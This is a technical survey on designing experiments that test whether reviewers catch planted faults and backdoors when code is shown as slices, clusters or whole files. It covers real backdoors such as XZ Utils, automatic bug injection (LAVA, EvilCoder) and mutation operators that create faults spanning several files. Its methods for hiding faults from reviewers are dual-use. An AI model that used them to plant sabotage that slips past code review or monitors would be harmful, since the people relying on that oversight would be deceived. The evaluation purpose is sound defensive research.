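A non-inferiority test checks whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. Medical researchers use it when the new method is cheaper or more convenient. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neurologists assess each stroke patient both by video and in person on the same day. Before such a study begins, the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. The new method passes if the whole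 interval lies above that loss.

Slices fail with a margin of 5 points, because the interval reaches down to −8.5, but they pass with a margin of 10 points. The margin can also be a ratio. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of breast screening, required the new detection rate to be more than 0.9 times the old one. The slices would fail that rule too, since the 95% interval for their retention runs from about 87% to 111%. An experimenter who chose the margin after seeing these numbers could therefore make the slices pass or fail. Another screening study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, fixed a margin of 5 points in advance for both missed cancers and false alarms. A review experiment could likewise fix a margin in advance for missed flaws in faulty copies and false alarms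 on clean ones.

A narrow margin requires many faults. If the two schemes were equal and disagreed as often as they do here, the experimenter would need about 900 faults for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points.

Even 900 faults would not fix the main problem with the pooled result. Of the 200 faults, 60 are spanning faults, and the other 140 are local, with all their evidence in one file. The two groups give opposite results:

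| Faults | Both schemes | Whole files only | Slices only | Neither | Retention | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 90 | 30 | 28 | 52 | 98% | −1.0 (−8.5 to +6.5) |
| 60 spanning | 10 | 20 | 4 | 26 | 47% | −26.7 (−41.2 to −12.2) |
| 140 local | 80 | 10 | 24 | 26 | 116% | +10.0 (+2.0 to +18.0) |

Reviewing whole files catches 30 of the spanning faults and reviewing slices catches 14, so slicing loses more than half of the detections that whole files give. Reviewing slices catches more of the local faults, 104 against 90. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out in the total. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for the spanning faults and 0.016 for the local ones, so neither difference looks like chance.

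Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, an overall score across seven kinds of behavior did not change even though two of them had clearly shifted. The remedy is to choose the groups before the experiment starts, because an experimenter who divides the faults in twenty different ways afterwards will probably find a striking difference by chance.

Comparing more than two schemes raises the same danger. Slices, clusters and whole files make three pairs, and each comparison has its own chance of a misleading result. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Lira and colleagues used, sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-value (0.05 divided by 3 for three pairs) and relaxes it for each one after that. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) instead starts by fitting a single statistical model to all the results, which separates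 the effect of each system from the difficulty of each question. Here the schemes would replace the systems, and the faults would replace the questions.

The oracle view can help explain the loss of spanning faults. Suppose the slices contain the whole evidence span for only 20 of the 60 faults, and all 14 that reviewers catch are among those 20. If reviewers also catch 14 of the same 20 with the oracle view, the extra lines in the slices probably did little to reduce detection. Reviewers could not catch the other 40 because the slices lacked some of the evidence, so a better slicer or a better choice of criterion would help more than better reviewers.

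The pooled retention also depends on the mix of faults, which the experimenter chooses. If the detection rates within each group stayed the same, a collection with 10% spanning faults would give slices a retention of 110%, and one with 50% would give 85%. An attacker who can choose what to plant would always choose spanning faults, which is why tests against attackers often use the worst group instead of the average. For ordinary bugs, a realistic mix depends on how often the faults developers make cross file boundaries.

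## Real faults and backdoors that cross file boundaries

Measuring how many real faults are spanning faults would require recording the evidence span of each fault in a large sample. Researchers have mostly counted the files that developers changed to fix each fault, which is easier. Others have taken functions out of their programs and tested whether experts could tell that they were vulnerable. In most collections, between 10% and 40% of fixes touch more than one file, but in one careful study of isolated functions, the experts needed outside code for every vulnerability.

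### How many files a fix touches

*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,138 vulnerabilities that automated testing had found in C and C++ projects, each with an input that still crashes the program. These corresponded to about 4,600 distinct patches, of which 63% changed a single file and 90% changed four or fewer. The collection covers only memory errors that cause a crash, so it leaves out faults like a missing permission check.

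For Python, *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) started from 1,200 security advisories rated high or critical and traced 696 of them to a fix. Only 80 of those fixes changed two or more Python files. This count excludes settings files and other non-Python files.

Collections of ordinary bugs give similar figures. In *GitBug-Java* (2024), the median fix changed one file and the largest changed 17, though 110 of the 199 bugs came from two projects. At least three quarters of the fixes in *Bears* (2019), another Java collection, changed a single file. In *BUGSPHP* (2024), which covers PHP, 76% did, but fixes to one, two and three files add up to 100%, so it seems to have excluded larger fixes. The highest share of single-file fixes comes from *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022), which covers programs that run on a blockchain.

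| Source | Sample | Fixes that changed two or more files |
|---|---|---|
| *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* | 696 Python vulnerability fixes | 11% (Python files only) |
| *BUGSPHP* | About 654,000 PHP bug fixes | 24% (apparently none above three files) |
| *Bears* | Java bug fixes | At most 25% |
| Mei and colleagues | About 4,600 C and C++ vulnerability patches | 37% |
| *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* | 3,259 Solidity bug fixes | Nearly 40% (Solidity files only) |

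Averages make fixes look much more spread out. In *Fixseeker*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 11,900 vulnerability fixes in six languages. Their totals give an average of 5.2 changed files per fix, from 2.5 in C and C++ to 8.8 in PHP. A few enormous commits can produce averages like these. In ARVO, for example, the median number of lines a patch adds is 6, but the mean is 229. The share of fixes that touch several files is therefore more informative than the average number of files.

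Cheng and colleagues also found that more than 70% of the fixes changed code in several separate places, which may be in the same file. Of these fixes, 69% addressed a vulnerability rated high or critical, compared with 57% of fixes to a single place. A test made up only of single-place faults would therefore underrepresent serious vulnerabilities.

### A one-line fix that needs other files

The number of files in a fix can be much smaller than the number a reviewer needs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, give an example from the database system MariaDB, where certain queries could crash the server. Developers fixed it by changing one line:

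```diff
 bool const_item() const {
-    return true;
+    return used_tables() == 0;
 }
```

The method checks whether an expression is constant. MariaDB's query optimizer relies on its result when it tries to speed up a query by applying a filter earlier. Because the old version always returned `true`, the optimizer treated some expressions as constants when they weren't, built an invalid plan and crashed.

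Nothing in the method looks wrong, since some expressions really are constant. To establish the fault, a reviewer needs to know which expressions this class can hold and to see the optimizer code that calls the method and acts on the result. That optimizer code is not in the file that contains `const_item()`, so showing the reviewer that complete file would not be enough. Yet by the number of files changed, this would be classified as a one-file fault.

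The example comes from PrimeVul, a dataset restricted to fixes that change a single function. Its makers wanted to exclude unrelated edits, but the restriction doesn't ensure that one function is enough to understand the fault. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) similarly kept only the 794 vulnerabilities whose fixes changed one source file, so that a model would have enough context. Some of these may still depend on code in other files.

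Fix size can also overstate the evidence span. To repair a function that writes past the end of a buffer, a developer may give it a new parameter for the buffer's size and update every call to it, in dozens of files. A reviewer might need only the function and one of those calls to see the fault. Developers may also correct the same mistake in twenty files at once, although a reviewer could find each copy by reading only the file that contains it.

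Commits also contain changes unrelated to the fault. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that 22% to 38% of the lines changed in a bug-fixing commit contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is documentation and tests. In production code, at least 60% of the changed lines contribute to the fix, so leaving out documentation and tests removes much of the problem. But a count based on one commit can miss part of a repair. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) notes that many entries in the US National Vulnerability Database list several patches for the same vulnerability.

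Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities*, examined 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. For each one, they identified the function that developers patched and the function where the harm occurs, for instance by reading beyond the end of an array. These were different functions in 24.3% of cases, and in those cases the path between them passed through 2.8 functions on average, counting both ends.

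They then tested the usual shortcut of assuming that a vulnerability crosses functions if its patch does. The shortcut missed 90.9% of the vulnerabilities that crossed functions and wrongly flagged 23.8% of those that didn't. Patches to several functions were therefore less common among the vulnerabilities that crossed functions than among the others. Counting the files a patch changes might work better than counting functions, but this result gives little reason to trust it. Similarly, only 54% of the patches in ARVO changed a function on the call stack, the list of functions still running when the program crashed, so the location of a repair is often a poor guide to where the harm occurs.

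### Functions that nobody can judge alone

In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) examined more directly what a reviewer needs to see. They drew 300 functions labelled vulnerable from three popular datasets, and two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking them against the original patches. Only 151 were the source of a vulnerability, and the researchers concluded that nobody could establish any of those vulnerabilities from the function alone.

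One of the functions divides a number by `num_splits`, which crashes the program if `num_splits` is zero. The crash can't happen if every caller checks the value first. Across the datasets, 40% to 47% of the vulnerabilities depended in this way on the arguments a function receives, and 43% to 52% depended on the behavior of another function. Most of the others involved global variables or type declarations.

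The same uncertainty affects safe code. Risse and colleagues took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent a reasonable program in which each would be vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. A reviewer who sees only a function and reports everything that could go wrong would therefore raise many false alarms. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) presents a system that works within this limit by reporting the conditions under which a function would be vulnerable, instead of giving a yes or no.

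The gap between 24.3% and 100% exists mostly because the two teams asked different questions. In the `num_splits` example, a developer could add a check just above the division, so the patch and the crash would be in the same function. Li, Li and colleagues would count that as a vulnerability within one function. Risse and colleagues would still say it depends on the callers, because a reviewer who can't see them can't be sure there was anything to fix.

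Neither figure measures the share of spanning faults, because code outside a function may still be in the same file. A short helper function is often next to its only caller, for example, and whole-file review would show both. Risse's standard is also stricter than everyday review, where a developer might add the check for zero without first proving that any caller passes zero. The most direct way to measure spanning faults would be to repeat this experiment with complete files. For each fault, drawn from many projects, two experts would see one file and judge whether it contains enough to establish the fault.

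### Four real backdoors

All the counts so far are of mistakes. Far fewer deliberate backdoors are on record, and in some of them part or all of the hidden code was outside the project's repository. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026), which introduces a backdoor detector called Lily, describes four attacks on widely used open-source software.

In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and committed a backdoor. It let anyone run code on a server using the altered version of PHP by sending it a specially written web request. The change was in the repository, where a reviewer of the source files could have seen it, and it was discovered before that version was officially released.

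Attackers broke into the servers that distributed ProFTPD in 2010 and vsFTPd in 2011, two programs that let users transfer files to and from a server, and replaced the release packages with versions containing a backdoor. In vsFTPd, logging in with the username `:)` opened a remote session with full control of the machine. The altered packages stayed available for several days. Neither backdoor was in the program's repository, so a review of the repository could not have found it, whether reviewers saw slices, clusters or whole files.

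**XZ Utils, 2024.** XZ Utils is a set of compression tools and a library that many other programs use. Attackers infiltrated the project and planted a multi-stage backdoor. It became active only when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, used the library, and it then gave the attackers unauthorized access. Kokkonis and colleagues place the backdoor in the project's Git repository. Other accounts generally add that the repository held the harmful code inside binary test files, while the build script that unpacked it appeared only in the release packages. If so, a review limited to the repository's source files would have missed both parts. Reviewers would have needed to compare the release with the repository, and to look at OpenSSH, a separate project, to understand what the backdoor was for. People discovered the backdoor because affected systems ran more slowly than they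 should have.

Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the discovery of these backdoors to manual inspection and chance, so the backdoors are a poor guide to how well review works. Those that nobody has found may be better hidden or more widely scattered. The incidents also can't show which review scheme works better, because no one gave the PHP commits to one group of reviewers as slices and to another as whole files. They do show where attackers have hidden code, so a red-team exercise that allows changes only to source files would leave out methods that attackers have already used.

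### What mix of faults to plant

Judging by the counts of changed files, it seems reasonable for between 10% and 40% of planted faults to span files, with 25% as a starting point for ordinary bugs. The true share could be higher for vulnerabilities, because a small fix often depends on code elsewhere.

Realistic choices within that range can make slicing look either helpful or harmful. In the invented example of 200 faults, reviewing slices caught more local faults than reviewing whole files did, but fewer than half as many spanning ones. If the detection rates in each group stayed the same, retention for slices would be 110% with 10% spanning faults and 92% with 40%. The two schemes would tie with about 27% spanning faults.

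It is safer to plant equal numbers of local and spanning faults and report the two groups separately. With 200 faults, a realistic mix might include only 50 spanning ones, too few for a precise estimate, while an equal split gives 100 of each. Readers can then calculate the overall result for the share of spanning faults they expect in their own code. The experimenter should sort the faults by their evidence spans, because sorting by the number of edited files would put the MariaDB fault in the local group.

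Attackers choose what to plant, so there is no natural share of backdoors that cross file boundaries for a test to copy. A realistic test should consist mainly of backdoors that span several files, with some parts in build scripts, binary test files and release packages. The experimenter should separately report backdoors hidden outside the reviewed files, because no way of splitting those files could have revealed them.

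## Automatically injected vulnerabilities: LAVA and its successors

Writing hundreds of faults by hand is slow, so several research groups have built programs that insert them. The best known is LAVA, which Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016. It adds memory errors to existing C programs and supplies an input that triggers each one. Researchers have mainly used its bugs to score fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes. A fuzzer runs the whole program, so its score doesn't depend on how the source code is divided for review. The same bugs could help test reviewers, but they would need a good deal of rebuilding first.

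### How LAVA makes a bug

LAVA first runs a program on an ordinary input file and uses taint analysis to track which input bytes each value is computed from. It then looks for values that are dead, uncomplicated and available. A value is dead if the bytes behind it have decided few or no branches, so changing them won't send the program down a different path. It is uncomplicated if it is a copy of input bytes, or nearly so, and anyone who controls the file can therefore choose it. It is available if the program holds it in a variable at the point being examined.

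Next, LAVA picks an attack point, a place that the program reaches later in the same run and where a wrong value could corrupt memory. In the 2016 version this is always an argument in a function call. If the chosen value is no longer within reach there, LAVA adds code to save it and fetch it back. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues give an example from `file`, a Unix tool that identifies file types. In simplified form, the added code looks like this:

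```c
/* encodings.c: save four bytes of the input */
lava_set(first_four_bytes);

/* readcdf.c, later in the same run: fetch them */
cdf_read_header(&info + lava_get() * (lava_get() == 0x6c617661), &h);
```

The comparison gives 1 if the four bytes match the constant, which encodes the letters "lava", and 0 if they don't. On almost every input, the program therefore adds zero to the address of `info`. If the input contains "lava" in the right place, the program adds a huge number to the address and uses memory it shouldn't. A random four-byte value would match about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

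Finally, LAVA recompiles the program, writes "lava" into the first four bytes of the input file and runs the program on that file. It keeps the bug only if the program crashes, with the altered file as proof. Simple rule-based changes don't come with such proof. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues replaced a safer text-copying function with a riskier one throughout the command shell `bash`, the shell crashed immediately.

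The LAVA paper tested 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs. The share that worked ranged from 9.6% in `bash` to 53.2% in `readelf`, and the paper estimated that the four programs could hold almost 400,000 working bugs. But the candidates in `readelf` involved only 2 of its 12 source files, and those in the network tool `tshark` involved 122 of 1,272. LAVA can only use code that runs on the chosen input, and the paper used one input per program. An experimenter who wants faults that link many modules would need many more inputs.

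### The first results

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built two collections of injected bugs and tested a fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool on them, without naming either tool. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which input would make a program follow each path. The first collection, LAVA-1, has 69 bugs in `file`, each in its own copy of the program. Some bugs are triggered only by one exact value, and others by any value in a range. With five hours per bug, the fuzzer found 23 and the symbolic execution tool found 6. The fuzzer found 20 of the 26 bugs with the widest ranges, but none of the 22 that needed an exact value or one of 128 values.

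The second collection, LAVA-M, puts many bugs at once into each of four small Unix utilities. Each tool had five hours per program:

| Program | Found by either tool | By symbolic execution | By the fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `who` | 18 of 2,136 | 18 | 0 |
| `md5sum` | 2 of 57 | 0 | 2 |
| `base64` | 14 of 44 | 9 | 7 |
| `uniq` | 7 of 28 | 0 | 7 |
| All four | 41 of 2,265 | 27 | 16 |

Together the tools found under 2% of the bugs, but that figure mostly reflects `who`, which contained most of the bugs. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129, or 18%. The bugs in `who` were also far from independent, since all 18 that the symbolic tool found there used one of two input values.

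These scores are now out of date. In later experiments reported in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, the fuzzers Angora, Eclipser and even the older AFL found most of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours.

### EvilCoder, Bug-Injector and Rode0day

Whereas LAVA adds new code, *EvilCoder* (Pewny and Holz, 2020; first presented in 2016) weakens protection that a program already has. It starts from a dangerous operation, such as copying some number of bytes into a buffer, and traces that number back through the source code to something a user controls, such as a file. It then looks for checks along the path and disables them, for instance by changing `length > 256` to `length > 512`.

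EvilCoder tested this on the image library libpng, which once let an oversized colour palette overflow a 256-byte buffer. It started from the repaired version and disabled the check that the repair had added. The palette's length passes through ten functions in five files and changes name eight times. The shortest path from the file to the buffer includes 37 checks, only five of which involve the value being traced. This bug is much more like an ordinary spanning fault than LAVA's example, because the edit is tiny, adds no odd new function and depends on code in several files.

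EvilCoder's drawback is that it doesn't supply inputs that trigger its bugs. Pewny and Holz argue that a check would usually be unnecessary if no input could fail it, but they don't confirm that each bug can be triggered. For libpng, they could rely on a known attack. For a new bug, a reviewer who reports nothing might be right, because another check may still protect the program.

*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) describes Bug-Injector, a system that inserts short buggy snippets into a program. Each snippet has blanks for variable names and a condition that must hold for the bug to occur. The system runs the program's own tests, records the values of variables at every statement and looks for a point where the condition holds. In the search tool `grep`, for example, it found a point where the variable `lastout` held no valid address,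 and inserted a line that copies data to that address. The invalid value comes from the program's normal behaviour, and the test that reached this point triggers the bug.

Kashyap and colleagues used this to test two static analysers, tools that look for bugs without running the program. They took 16 small bugs from the analysers' own documentation and tests, and made 591 buggy versions of `grep` and the web server nginx. Clang Static Analyzer found 72% of the bugs in one setting and 64% in another, and Infer found 46%. Infer found only half of the copies in `grep` and 18% of those in nginx even when the bugs came from its own documentation and tests. Comparing the same bug in a small example and a large program is close to what a review experiment does. But the analysers missed bugs for reasons that wouldn't affect a person. For example, Infer reported nothing in any function that contained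 one kind of declaration.

Rode0day was a monthly bug-finding competition that began in May 2018. Fasano, one of its organisers, reports that in the first year they injected thousands of bugs into more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders. Most of the bugs came from newer versions of LAVA. People wrote a few by hand, and bugs in one program came from Apocalypse, a system by Roy, Pandey and colleagues that combines symbolic execution with automatic program writing. In *AutoCTF*, Hulin, Davis and colleagues also used injected bugs in capture-the-flag contests, where teams attack and defend programs. The contestants looked for ways to break a running program, which is a different task from reviewing parts of its source.

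| System | What it changes | What the experimenter knows about each bug |
|---|---|---|
| LAVA | Adds code that carries input bytes to a later function call | Both locations, and an input that crashes the program |
| EvilCoder | Weakens or removes existing checks | The path from the user's data to the dangerous operation, but no triggering input |
| Bug-Injector | Inserts a buggy snippet that uses the program's own variables | The inserted lines, the type of bug and a triggering input |
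| Rode0day | Mostly uses variants of LAVA | Usually a triggering input, though one LAVA variant supplies none |

### How injected bugs differ from real ones

LAVA's bugs share the same helper functions and the same structure, and most of them contain the constant that triggers them. A fuzzer can exploit this without understanding the program. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* reports that AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs by itself and 655 when given a list of constants copied out of the compiled program.

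Results like these raise the worry that developers tune their tools to the collection. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* warns that the gap between injected and real bugs makes this possible, but it doesn't show that anyone did it on purpose. A high score can mislead whether or not anyone did. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites a comparison in which Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs and AFL found fewer, but AFL did better on some real vulnerabilities.

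LAVA's developers had already tried to make the bugs less obvious. Sridhar (2018), in *Adding diversity and realism to LAVA, a vulnerability addition system*, added fake bugs beside the real ones, varied the surrounding code and made the path of the data more complex. In the resulting "dataflow" mode, the saved values travel in a local array that one function passes to the next, instead of sitting in a global array. A later mode combines three input values. One of its conditions is

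xy − z = C

where x, y and z come from the input and C is a constant. It looks harder than matching a single value, but several fuzzers simply set x and y to zero, which leaves −z = C. Angora typically solved one such bug in about 100 seconds.

Geng and colleagues compared 2,669 artificial bugs with 80 real memory vulnerabilities from 40 products. The artificial ones came from LAVA-M, Rode0day and a US government competition whose programs and bugs experts had written by hand. They ran each program on its triggering input and examined the conditions on the way to the crash:

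| | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Expert-written | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with 32-bit signed integers | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Comparisons with single characters | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Input transformed on the way to the bug | 0% | 8% | 40% | 62% |

Triggering a real bug also tends to take more than reaching the right line with the right constant, whereas a LAVA-M bug crashes the program as soon as the constant matches. Geng and colleagues describe a real bug in which the program copies text into a 128-byte buffer, which overflows only if the text is too long.

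They then altered the bugs in `base64` to be more realistic and ran AFL on each version five times. With a realistic mix of comparisons, AFL recorded many more crashes, because single characters are easier to guess than four-byte numbers. When they instead transformed the input first, AFL found nothing. With both changes, AFL recorded fewer crashes than with the mixed comparisons alone, but still clearly more than with the original bugs. Making a bug more realistic can therefore make it easier to find. However, the experiment counted distinct crashes, and one bug can cause several.

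*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* describes a much larger experiment, with eight fuzzers, 16 buggy programs from Rode0day, the four from LAVA-M and more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained at least 50 bugs that people had reported in the normal way, and the fuzzers found none of them. The setup made these bugs harder to find, because most of them needed a memory-checking tool that the researchers had not turned on, and the 17 in one program needed different command-line options.

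The locations of the bugs provide better evidence. In three programs, 172 of 204 injected bugs were at most one step from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour. By contrast, to reach two real bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside that code. This explains how injected bugs can have unusually awkward triggers, as Geng and colleagues found, and still be easier to find overall. A bug's location matters less for reviewers, who can open a rarely used source file as easily as any other.

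### What the bugs can show about splitting

LAVA's bug in `file` is a spanning fault by location, because the program saves the input bytes in `encodings.c` and misuses them in `readcdf.c`. A backward slice from the call in `readcdf.c` would trace the value through `lava_get` to `lava_set` in `encodings.c`, so the reviewer would see both the save and the misuse. Reviewing one file at a time would separate them.

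But a reviewer with only `readcdf.c` would hardly need the other half. The line fetches a number from a function called `lava_get`, compares it with an unexplained constant and adds it to an address. Anyone who has seen one of these bugs can find the others by searching for the function's name. LAVA has been public since 2016, so that name was probably in a language model's training data. With these bugs, the realism gap could hide most of the loss that file-by-file review causes.

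The bugs also affect how the code is split, so renaming the helpers would not be enough. In LAVA-M, the helpers keep saved values in a global array. A slicing tool that treats an array as a single variable would connect every `lava_get` with every `lava_set`. In `who`, which has more than 2,000 bugs, a slice meant to show one bug could include code from hundreds of others. When the bugs lie in several files, the helpers also create new links between those files, so a clustering tool might group two files it would have separated in the original program.

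The dataflow mode avoids the global array, but it leaves traces in more places because each function that passes the array along needs an extra parameter. A reviewer might notice a parameter that serves no purpose in any one of those functions. A slice from the attack point would include the whole chain, even the functions that only pass the array on.

The utilities in LAVA-M are so small that a reviewer would have little reason to split them. LAVA-1 is more suitable, because `file` has about 11,000 lines in 19 source files and each copy contains one injected bug. But the injected bugs are all buffer overflows, and the input bytes usually reach them unchanged, so reviewers would rarely have to follow a value through several calculations.

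Scores for fuzzers and static analysers can't fill this gap, because even the static analysers, which read source code, were given complete programs. Kashyap and colleagues ran both analysers on LAVA-1, and neither detected any of the 69 bugs. This result is weak evidence about human reviewers, who may notice the strange-looking line at once.

### Rebuilding the bugs for reviewers

LAVA records the source file and line at both ends of each bug, so an experimenter can select bugs whose ends are in different files. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues found that the program often reaches the two ends close together in time, but they didn't report how many bugs cross files. The two recorded locations are only a first estimate of the evidence span. Someone still has to check what else a reviewer needs, such as the size of a buffer, and whether either file alone reveals the bug.

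The experimenter then has to remove the helper calls and constants. Ideally, the input would reach the attack point through the program's existing variables and functions, with names that fit the surrounding code. Bug-Injector comes closer, but its published `grep` example includes a "POTENTIAL FLAW" comment just above the inserted line. The experimenter would have to delete such comments from every copy.

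The triggering inputs make this rewriting much safer because the experimenter can run the program on the saved input after each edit and confirm that the bug still works. LAVA also creates some bugs by accident, such as reading through an uninitialized pointer. In a few cases the tools under test found these bugs instead of the intended ones, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove them and start again. A review experiment would also need to remove accidental bugs.

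If only the faulty copy carries data from one file to another in an unusual way, reviewers can learn to report anything unusual. One remedy, based on Sridhar's fake bugs, is to put similar but harmless code into the clean copies. Reviewers would then have to explain why one version is dangerous and the other isn't. Each faulty copy should also contain only one real bug.

A better starting point may be to weaken an existing check, as EvilCoder does, and keep the bug only if some input then crashes the program, as LAVA requires. In libpng, that would give a small, natural-looking edit with the evidence for the bug in several files, but this method would still produce mainly memory errors. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues doubted that LAVA could ever insert logic errors or cryptographic flaws, so a fault like the 42-day session limit has to come from another method, such as mutation or a language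 model.

LAVA is still available, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues package it for Ubuntu 22.04. One contributor to the project aims to generate new inputs so that LAVA can plant bugs away from the most commonly executed code. That could spread the bugs over more files, but the helper calls would still need replacing before anyone used the bugs to test reviewers.

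## Building faults that span modules

Mutation and language models can produce logic errors that LAVA can't, but most faults they produce are confined to one function or file. A test of splitting needs faults whose evidence lies in several files. One way to create them is to pick a link between two files and break an assumption that the code on both sides relies on, such as the unit of a number.

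### Mutation analysis

Developers use mutation analysis to judge how good their tests are. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. The rules for making these changes are called mutation operators. Typical operators replace `<` with `<=`, change a constant or delete a statement. A test "kills" a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

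The score is informative only under two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a small change to a correct program resembles a real mistake. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch simple faults tend to catch complex ones too. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) calls a complex fault coupled to several simpler ones when any test that catches all the simpler faults also catches the complex one.

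Some mutants are not faults at all. Course notes titled *Lecture 2* include this function:

```java
public int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b)
        return a;
    return b;
}
```

Changing `<` to `<=` affects only the case where `a` and `b` are equal, and then both versions return the same number. This is an equivalent mutant, so no test can detect the change. A review experiment that included it would record a missed fault when a reviewer correctly reported nothing. An experimenter should therefore keep a mutant only if some test passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

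### Do mutants stand in for real faults?

Just and colleagues compared about 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, the developers had added or strengthened a test that exposes it. For 73% of the faults, this test also killed mutants that the other tests had missed. Another 10% would need new or stronger mutation operators, such as one that swaps arguments, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much code the tests ran.

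The results look weaker when counted by mutant. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but fewer than 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. The share of mutants matters more to someone planting faults, because most mutants picked at random would not be strongly coupled to any of the real faults.

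Writing faults by hand has its own bias. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, while hand-seeded faults seemed harder to detect. Whether mutants can substitute for real faults may also depend on what researchers use them for. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites a study by Patterson and colleagues which concluded that mutants may be a poor substitute for comparing ways to order tests.

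All of these studies measured tests, not reviewers. A test catches any mutant that changes a result it checks, however hard the change is to see. If a mutant turns the `<=` in `gate.py` into `>=`, the first login test will fail, but a reviewer could easily miss the change. Conversely, a reviewer might notice a missing permission check that no test covers. Coupling therefore doesn't show that reviewers who find many mutants will find many real faults.

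### Why ordinary mutants are mostly local

An ordinary mutation operator changes one expression or statement regardless of the rest of the program. The result is often visibly wrong within the same function, such as a loop that skips the first item or a condition that contradicts the line below it. Viganò, Cornejo and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that standard operators imitate algorithmic mistakes and are unlikely to imitate components that exchange wrong data. Their example is satellite software whose components use different measurement systems.

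The DaMAT method alters the messages between components while the program runs. This is useful for judging tests, but it wouldn't help in a review experiment because the components' source code stays the same. The only unusual thing for a reviewer to find would be the added code that alters the messages.

A one-line change can still create a fault that spans modules, as the constant in `policy.py` did, but ordinary mutation operators create such faults only by chance. Three other kinds of mutation are more likely to affect the connections between parts of a program.

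**Interface mutation.** Delamaro, Maldonado and colleagues (1998), in *Interface Mutation Test Adequacy Criterion*, change only the code through which functions exchange data. When function F calls function G in a language like C, data can cross in four ways: in arguments that G receives as copies, in arguments that G can modify, in global variables, and in the value that G returns. Some of their operators edit the call inside F, for example by removing an argument or swapping two:

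```diff
 # thumbnails.py
-small = resize(image, width, height)
+small = resize(image, height, width)
```

Some image libraries put height first and others put width first, so a reviewer needs to see the definition of `resize` in another file to know that this call is wrong.

Other operators edit the body of G, but the change takes effect only when G is called from the chosen place in F. This helps a tester examine one connection at a time, but a reviewer would notice the extra code needed to check where the call came from. For a review experiment, it is better to edit the call itself or to change G for every caller.

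Delamaro and colleagues exclude faults where G receives correct data and produces the wrong output before returning, because no wrong value passes between the functions. They include faults where G receives correct data and returns a wrong result, but a reviewer would be able to find many of these by reading only G. For example, if a function called `average` divides by the wrong number, its own code may be enough to reveal the mistake.

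**Class-level mutation.** Jeevarathinam and Thanamani (2010), in *Test Case Generation using Mutation Operators and Fault Classification*, list 24 operators that Ma and colleagues developed for Java. Seven concern inheritance, which lets one class reuse or replace the methods of another. One of these deletes a replacement method:

```diff
 // AdminSession.java
 class AdminSession extends Session {
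-    int maxAgeSeconds() { return 900; }
 }
```

If `Session.java` sets the limit to 3,600 seconds, administrators stay logged in for an hour instead of 15 minutes, but nothing left in either file is wrong. A reviewer could establish the fault only if something else recorded the intended limit, such as a login page notice that administrators are logged out after 15 minutes. Without such a record, the mutant would be a poor planted fault, even though it changes the program's behavior and a test could kill it.

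**Higher-order mutation.** A higher-order mutant combines two or more changes in the same copy of the program, as *Towards Effective and Efficient High Order Mutation* explains. Here, two files originally made the same check:

```diff
 # api.py
 def pay(request):
-    require(request.amount > 0)
     transfer(request.payer, request.payee, request.amount)

 # ledger.py
 def transfer(payer, payee, amount):
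-    require(amount > 0)
     payer.balance -= amount
     payee.balance += amount
```

If all payments go through `pay`, deleting either check alone does no harm, but deleting both lets a payment of −50 take money from the person who should receive it. A reviewer who sees only one file can reasonably assume that the other file contains the check.

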